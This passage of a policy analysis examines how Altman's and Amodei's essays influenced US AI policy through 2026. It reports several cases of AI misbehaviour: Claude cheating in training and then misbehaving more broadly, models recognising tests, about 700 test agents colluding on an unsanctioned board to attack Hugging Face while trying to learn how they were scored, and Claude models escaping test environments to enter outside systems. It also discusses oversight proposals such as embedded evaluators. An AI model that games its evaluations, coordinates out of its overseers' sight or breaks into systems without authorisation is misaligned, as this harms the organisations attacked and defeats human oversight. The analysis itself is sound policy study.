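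The evidence better supports the view that OpenAI's commercial position shaped its requests. Altman called for strict oversight when it was general or years away, but the company tried to soften or stop rules that might soon have applied to it. His essays also omit the most awkward change, which concerns the licensing agency he recommended to the Senate. "Our principles", published three years after that recommendation, promises that OpenAI will be transparent about why its principles change, but it does not discuss the agency. Brockman has helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign against state AI rules. OpenAI says it does not direct the group.

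None of this shows that Altman was insincere about the danger, since an executive can believe that AI needs strict rules and still find reasons to oppose any that would slow down his own company. He wrote the 2015 posts before he had an AI company to protect, and he sounds more alarmed in them than in almost anything he has published since.

### How his proposals reached officials

No statute has adopted a distinctive proposal from Altman's essays. Several of his ideas did reach officials, mostly through meetings.

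| Proposal | First major text | Direct contact with officials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government insight into large training runs | February 2023 | White House and Senate, May 2023 | Reporting rule in Biden's October 2023 order, repealed in January 2025 |
| A licensing agency | 2015, for a new agency | Senate, May 2023 | A senators' outline, but no law |
| More energy and data centres | July 2024 | White House, September 2024 | A federal task force, then orders by Biden and Trump in 2025 |
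| Public ownership of AI wealth | March 2021 | Trump administration, from early 2025 | Trump interested; talks still early in July 2026 |
| An international body | May 2023 | G7 summit, June 2026 | Leaders discussed a standards forum |

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman testify in May 2023, published an outline for an AI law that September that included an independent licensing body. Their interest in licensing is easier to trace to that hearing than to Altman's blog post from eight years earlier. Biden's reporting rule resembles what Altman wrote in a February 2023 essay, but researchers and other companies were recommending similar measures, and the essay did not contain the rule's numerical threshold.

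Government action matched OpenAI's wishes most closely on infrastructure. On 12 September 2024 Altman and the heads of several other companies discussed data centres at the White House, which announced a task force the same day. "The Intelligence Age" came out 11 days later, so it cannot have prompted the task force. His newspaper article in July could have helped, but the other companies at the meeting wanted the same things. In January 2025 Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

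Altman's proposal for public ownership is the best evidence that one of his own ideas reached a president. According to Nolan, Altman had been pitching it privately to officials since early 2025. When reporters asked Trump about it in June 2026, he said it "could be a beautiful thing" (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed taking 50% of the leading AI companies, which probably made voluntarily giving the government a small stake more attractive to the industry. The administration was also already comfortable with owning shares, since the government had acquired 9.9% of Intel the previous August, although OpenAI first approached officials before that deal.

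The 2026 offer is much smaller than the 2021 tax. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute 5% of its shares. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or $170 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's earlier calculation. Under the 2021 tax, OpenAI would have paid about that much every two years.

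An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer of shares a "political move" to win favour with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The timing supports this, because the news came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman had published a version of the idea in an essay five years earlier. The essay is evidence that he believed in shared ownership before it could help him in Washington, even if the offer also suited the company. A gift of shares might need an act of Congress.

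Altman spoke to G7 leaders before he published his proposal for an international forum. He was the first chief executive to speak at a lunch with the leaders on 17 June 2026, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). On 1 July, his *Financial Times* article proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, assess risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the idea only if governments and civil society had a role and the standards were enforceable.

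The Trump administration's reviews of new models in 2026 resemble Altman's 2015 suggestion that companies should regularly show regulators what their systems can do, although by 2026 he was no longer asking for anything as strict as these reviews. They were officially voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, which is close to the requirement Altman had called disastrous a year earlier. OpenAI complied, though Altman said the process was not quite "optimal".

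## Dario Amodei's essays from 2024 to mid-2026

Dario Amodei commented on drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, led research at OpenAI and left to co-found Anthropic. Between October 2024 and June 2026 he published five long essays relevant to policy on his website. Anthropic has lobbied for much of what he asks for in them, so its requests are easier to predict from his writing than OpenAI's are from Altman's. American officials often did the opposite of what he asked, and when they did what he wanted, other people had usually asked for it too.

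### The first three essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described what might go right with AI. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

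Amodei borrowed an idea from economics to judge how fast such a system could change the world. Extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, such as data or time for experiments, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. He was most hopeful about biology, where he thought a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drove more than half of all progress. Powerful AI might make such discoveries ten times as often.

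Amodei was less hopeful about politics, because AI could help dictators as easily as democracies. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries and share AI's benefits with countries that joined.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Some people concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the low cost was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year, and the model underlying DeepSeek's was about a year newer than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He also judged it weak enough that it should have needed only half the spending.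 It could therefore have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without being a breakthrough. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone would need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion. A million chips would cost $20 billion at that price. He thought smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but not one of $10 billion or more, so strict export controls could produce a "unipolar" world, in which only the United States and its allies had powerful AI.

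Three months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote about research on what happens inside AI models. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so its makers often cannot explain why it did something. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. By 2027, Amodei wanted the equivalent of a brain scan that could reliably detect most problems in a model. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to keep restricting chip exports, because a lead of a year or two over China would give this research time to mature.

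The second and third essays conflict over how to use that lead. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei argues that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help to build better AI. In the interpretability essay, he suggests that democracies use part of the lead to work on safety. A government that believed the first argument would be reluctant to give up any of its lead, and Aschenbrenner's argument faces the same difficulty.

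### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and working ten times as fast as everyone else. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might hire them, or a dictator might control them. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most other people out of work or change the world faster than it could adapt.

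Amodei argued that AI trained to obey could still turn on people, but rejected the view that training will inevitably make it seek power. He based his argument on strange results from Anthropic's experiments. In one, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training exercises where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, decided it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers fixed this by inviting it to cheat and explaining that this would help them understand the exercises. Amodei suspects that training contains many such traps, and that nobody will notice some of them in time. Testing may not catch them, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was being tested.

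Of the ways people might deliberately misuse AI, Amodei worried most about biological weapons. Few people have both the skill and the desire to release a plague, but an AI that coached a beginner through each step would remove the need for skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company added filters, which account for nearly 5% of running costs in some models, and Amodei feared that competitors would remove theirs to save money. He also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers had filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

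To prevent dictatorship, Amodei opposed selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He argued that democracies should arm themselves with AI in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda entirely, but thought fully autonomous weapons had legitimate uses and needed strict oversight.

The essay was alarming, but the regulation Amodei asked for was mild. He wanted governments to begin with disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 and add stricter rules only when there was better evidence of specific dangers. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though by the autumn he was calling for a slower pace. He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on chips and regulation.

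Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay's warnings on the day it was published. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) evaluated the essay's recommendations the same day as a possible guide for state and federal regulators. These responses show that the essay quickly drew attention from people who follow policy, but they are not evidence that it affected policy.

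### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

By June 2026, Amodei thought there was now evidence to justify regulation. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and called for AI to be regulated like aircraft. Anthropic published a proposed law on testing with the essay.

| Subject | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Disclosure first, stricter rules as evidence grows | Compulsory testing, and a government power to block release |
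| Lost jobs | Better data, and higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies | Wage insurance and incentives to keep staff; income support if losses last |
| Surveillance | New civil-liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment | Stop officials buying personal data in bulk from private companies |
| Autonomous weapons | Great caution and more oversight | Ban them inside the country; elsewhere, make them answerable to courts and legislatures |
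| China | No chips, chip-making tools or data centres | Tighter controls, coordinated by a coalition of democracies |

Independent assessors would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The assessors could be a public agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a release, but only over these four dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

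Amodei said he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have made companies spend their effort on the wrong tests. He said Anthropic had repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, which is easier to correct than a statute.

Amodei wanted new drugs to be approved faster. They typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he feared that a flood of AI-designed treatments would overwhelm the agencies. He argued that agencies should decide now what evidence would allow AI simulations to replace some animal tests and control groups.

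His most unusual proposal was that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A law granting this right would be much better evidence of his influence than a law on testing models or taxing AI companies, because many people had already suggested those.

Some people with influence over policy read the essays before publication. Amodei thanked Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's expert group, for comments on drafts of both 2026 essays. The June acknowledgements also name Jason Matheny of RAND and Brad Carson, a leader of the Public First network, to which Anthropic had given $20 million in February. Any of Amodei's ideas that later appear in official documents may have come through such contacts.

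### Chip exports

Amodei wanted as few advanced American chips as possible to reach China, so each export decision moved US policy closer to his position or further from it.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden limits chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's officials abandon Biden's January rule | Looser |
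| July–August 2025 | Officials agree to license H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200, for a 25% share | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets terms for H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | Advanced chips abroad need a licence if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

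The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip is the policy that best matches Amodei's recommendations. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier controls, and Amodei had written in January that the government should ban it. But according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, suggested stronger controls at a Senate hearing the same week that Amodei's essay appeared. DeepSeek's success probably prompted both men, so the essay may not have influenced Lutnick.

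The restriction lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the government reversed it, and Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with China about rare-earth minerals. Amodei had nothing comparable to offer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compared chip sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The essay appeared about two weeks after the Commerce Department set its terms for the H200, and the department did not withdraw them.

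The November 2026 rule deals with a weakness in Amodei's original argument. He had explained how hard it would be to smuggle a million chips into China, but Chinese labs could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

In June Amodei also endorsed the MATCH bill, which concerns chip-making equipment, and the OVERWATCH bill, which would give Congress a say over chip sales. On 3 December lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Amodei has had more support in Congress than in the White House, which often gave more weight to trade and Nvidia's sales.

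### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei objected in *The New York Times* on 5 June. In a passage quoted by Quartz, he called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and wrote that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He wanted a federal disclosure standard instead. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

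Others had already objected to the ban. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in mid-May, and 260 state legislators, from all 50 states according to Inside Privacy, did so two days before his article. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* also lists 17 Republican governors, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents. A group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also asked senators to remove the ban.

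Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as supporters of the ban. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* adds OpenAI and Google. Amodei's article showed that the leading AI companies disagreed, which made it harder to present the ban as something the whole industry needed.

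The margin of the vote exaggerates how one-sided the contest was. Over seven weeks the sponsors weakened the ban and tied it to broadband funding (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). In the last weekend Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn then withdrew, citing problems with the wording, and joined a Democrat in proposing to delete the whole provision. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" with her support (quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). After she withdrew, the ban had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

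Several things may have changed Blackburn's mind. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* describes a campaign by conservatives such as the activist Mike Davis, who went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". Blackburn also represented a state with a large music industry and had long worked on children's safety online. Neither she nor Cruz mentions Amodei in the explanations that WCCB Charlotte quotes.

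*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported six days before Amodei's article that Anthropic had also been privately urging members of Congress to vote against preemption, which annoyed the White House. Amodei's article may have helped a little to defeat the ban, but the ban would very probably have failed without it. Congress did not adopt the disclosure standard he had proposed instead.

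### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

Trump signed his order on frontier AI at the start of June 2026. It asked companies to give the government access to new models voluntarily but did not require government approval, as the Miami Herald noted when it reported on Amodei's essay later that month. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, says that barely a day after the signing, companies were lobbying Congress harder for relief from state laws.

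Amodei thanked the administration for moving "incrementally" towards a greater role for government, then asked for mandatory tests. This essay cannot have caused the order, because he wrote it in response. His January essay doesn't closely match the order either, because it asked mainly for disclosure. Anthropic did influence the government's thinking, but more through Mythos than through Amodei's writing.

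The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, while the company negotiated. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to take a dangerous model off the market, and his own company was the first forced to withdraw models. But he had wanted Congress to create that power, independent assessors to test for four named risks, and safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The department instead used export controls. The episode shows why he wanted those limits, but it is weak evidence that the department was following his advice.

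Anthropic responded by lobbying more. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, lobbying on issues including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that many people had warned him that criticising government policy could lead to unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's value had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been criticising policy. A month later, Anthropic was in open conflict with the Defense Department.

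The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might carry out sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

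Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

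Amodei's writing had won him very little goodwill. He had argued for years that democracies needed military AI, and Anthropic had supplied it, yet officials treated the company as a danger over two exceptions that he had explained in public. His public positions may even have made officials more hostile. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, and the California ruling supports the view that officials punished the company for what it said.

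The dispute probably influenced Amodei's next essay, and any effect the essays had on the dispute was probably smaller. In June he asked Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country and to limit bulk purchases of personal data. These measures would put into law much of what he had failed to get in a contract.

### Does Amodei exaggerate, and does Anthropic profit?

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Huang, whose company loses sales because of the export controls Amodei wants, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this a lie. Fortune (2025) reports that others have called Anthropic's disclosures of its models' faults "safety theater", which Amodei also denies. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay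 on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's safety work can also be a commercial advantage.

Amodei's best reply is that the laws he has supported exempt small companies. SB 53 and a similar New York law base the exemption on revenue, and the testing he proposed in June would apply only above a computing threshold. Anthropic would have to pass the same tests. It has also given up revenue by cutting off Chinese-controlled customers.

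But this reply does not cover open models. Amodei would require every developer of advanced models to protect its weights, which is impossible for a company that publishes them. His proposal could therefore exclude the most capable open models, which compete with Anthropic's products, and he does not discuss this. There may be good safety reasons to exclude them, as Bengio argued about SB 1047, but Amodei should have given them.

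Unlike critics who find Amodei too cautious, The New Republic objects to the quasi-religious language in which he and Altman describe their companies, and doubts that AI is as indispensable as they make it sound. It still favours stringent regulation, so it disagrees with him more about how important his company is than about what governments should do.

His forecasts have an uneven record. His 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have since certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The employment data so far show a much smaller and less certain effect, though most of that period is still to come.

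Other readers think he makes the danger sound too manageable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and was slightly encouraged about Anthropic, but also saw major problems. Amodei had written in the essay that a realistic goal for 2026 was to train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. Eight months later, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, since current models are not superintelligent, but Amodei expected far stronger models within a few years.

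Amodei defended mild rules by arguing that extreme demands without evidence had caused a political backlash after 2023, and that stricter laws could follow once the dangers were clear. This approach works only if lawmakers can act after the first clear evidence of danger but before the first serious harm. In June he wrote that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress, and that Congress could take several years to pass a law.

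## "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the response in Washington

In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable. On 12 September he published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down, and 17 days later he and five other executives signed a safety pledge with President Trump at the White House. The pledge, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted, put no limit on the pace of development. Senators had begun negotiating a bill closer to what Amodei wanted before his essay appeared, but their talks had stalled by the day of the signing.

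### The staff letter and a summer of incidents

Amodei took his title from *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from employees of AI companies. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, and eventually 1,171. The employees wanted the US government to help develop tools that could slow AI later, in case it advanced faster than the people building it could keep up with. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

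That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Meta and Anthropic then disclosed their own incidents, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

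By early September, warnings had also come from inside the labs, including Jakub Pachocki's essay and statements by researchers who had resigned. Amodei's essay came late to a debate that was already prominent, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

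Google DeepMind gave mixed evidence about the acceleration. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Six weeks later the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). METR's investigation supports Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, but his forecast about the botnet is a personal estimate, and the period it covers does not end until September 2027.

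Amodei also wrote that he had not supported the 2023 pause letter because he thought researchers would have learned little about alignment from the models of that time, which could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

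This argument covers only one use of extra time. The organisers of the 2023 letter also wanted governments to catch up, and Amodei himself had complained in June that governments were acting too late. Even if researchers had learned little about alignment during a pause in 2023, it might still have helped lawmakers.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He did not mean that companies should stop training. He also did not say how much time would be adequate, so an outside evaluator could not tell whether a company had taken enough.

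### The three steps

Amodei proposed, as a first step, that every frontier company host "embedded evaluators", a team from an outside body such as METR with the same continuous access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Access to training matters because some models can detect tests and may behave better during them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies.

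He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. However, bank supervisors work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR is a non-profit with no such power, so its staff would depend on the company's goodwill unless a law protected their access.

The second step was for frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Under American antitrust law, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution as a cartel, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would endanger the public. Congress could pass an exemption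 for AI safety. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve some voluntary agreements and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Amodei did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order.

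### The first reactions

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, but Trump dismissed it.

Karpf, a scholar of political communication, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's essay partly supported Karpf's objection, since it said that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether pacing protects the leader depends on the kind of limit that companies or governments choose. A limit on how fast everyone may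 advance would preserve the lead, while a fixed ceiling on capability would let the others catch up.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company staff publish their letter |
| 10–11 September | News reports describe a bipartisan Senate bill and disagreements over it |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay |
| 15–16 September | Senators and advocacy groups press Congress to act |
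| Week before the accord | State dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping |
| 27 September | Dinner with Trump |
| 29 September | Senate talks reported at a standstill; executives sign the accord |
| October | Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes the sequel |

### The accord of 29 September

Trump had the leaders of the technology industry to lunch on 29 September, and some of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg and Amodei. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

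1. Controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
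4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

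| Amodei's essay | Closest part of the accord | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: outside evaluators with continuous, employee-like access | Layer 3: an external auditor or evaluator | Partial; no requirement to be inside the company |
| Step 1: evaluators examine training as well as finished models | Layer 1: the company monitors its own training | Same subject, different people |
| Step 1: evaluators report incidents | Layer 4: auditors report to a board committee | Weak |
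| Step 1: governments make every frontier company comply | Possible laws at some later time | Weak |
| Step 2: common safety standards | Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Close |
| Step 2: limits on the rate of progress | Nothing | None |
| Step 3: coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing | None |
| Nothing similar | Layer 2: an internal team checks the controls | None |

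Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". This is accurate for outside checks and common standards, but otherwise overstates the similarity. An auditor may visit once a year and mainly read what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator would be on site when something went wrong and could ask about matters the company had not thought to include. The accord also omits pacing, which was the reason Amodei wanted evaluators.

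On paper, the signatories accepted outside checks that California's SB 53 does not require, though SB 1047 would have made them compulsory.

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). In the order, the new term covers all AI, however simple, and not only systems far beyond human ability. The essayists' vocabulary will therefore appear much more often in federal documents after that date, but the increase will be very weak evidence of how officials think.

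### Who wrote the accord

Zuckerberg's role became public the next day. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at the state dinner for Xi the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account, drawn from Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and talked with him. He then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico's five sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

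All the sources are anonymous, and people close to an agreement often disagree about who deserves credit for it. But two newsrooms, each with several sources, reached the same conclusion, and that is better testimony than we have for most of the decisions discussed so far. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The form of the accord also fits Zuckerberg's authorship. Large companies commonly manage risk through internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. Meta agreed to such an arrangement in 2019, when it paid $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission and accepted compliance officers, an independent outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of its board. The accord applies much the same structure to AI. Amodei's comparison was with banks, whose outside supervisors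 work for the state, but the accord includes no such supervisors.

### What else could have produced it

The summer's incidents explain the accord's content better than the essay does. The accord's most unusual clause concerns models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their own models had done. Amodei discussed such incidents too, so he could still be a source for the clause, but officials and executives did not need the essay to learn about them. On 11 September, the day before the essay, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that agents hacking outside systems and warnings from departing researchers had increased the pressure on Congress and Trump.

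Zuckerberg's access explains why the response was a short pledge between executives and the president. Amodei was in a weaker position at the White House. Four days before the lunch, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The essay's ideas may have reached Trump at the dinner on 27 September, but Zuckerberg had already spoken with Johnson by then.

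The administration also had political reasons to want a pledge. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters had heard a great deal about rogue AI. A voluntary agreement let Trump respond without imposing new rules, which he opposed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

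The essay may still have made the accord easier to reach. Anthropic had already accepted continuous scrutiny from outsiders, and Altman and Musk had praised Amodei's plan, so their companies would have found it hard to refuse a milder promise to hire an auditor. Zuckerberg also had a reason to offer a common text before governments or rivals settled on something stricter. This is plausible and would explain why the accord came in late September rather than in August, soon after the Hugging Face attack. But other events happened in the same weeks, and the accounts of how Zuckerberg came to write the draft start with Johnson, not the essay. The accord would probably have been much the same if Amodei had written nothing.

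### The hotline with China

Amodei's third step seemed to make progress within two weeks. During Xi's state visit, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November sequel.

Governments prepare state visits for months, so an essay published in mid-September is unlikely to have put the hotline on the agenda. American and Chinese officials had already held their first formal meeting on AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The idea of a hotline dates back at least to 1963, when Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis.

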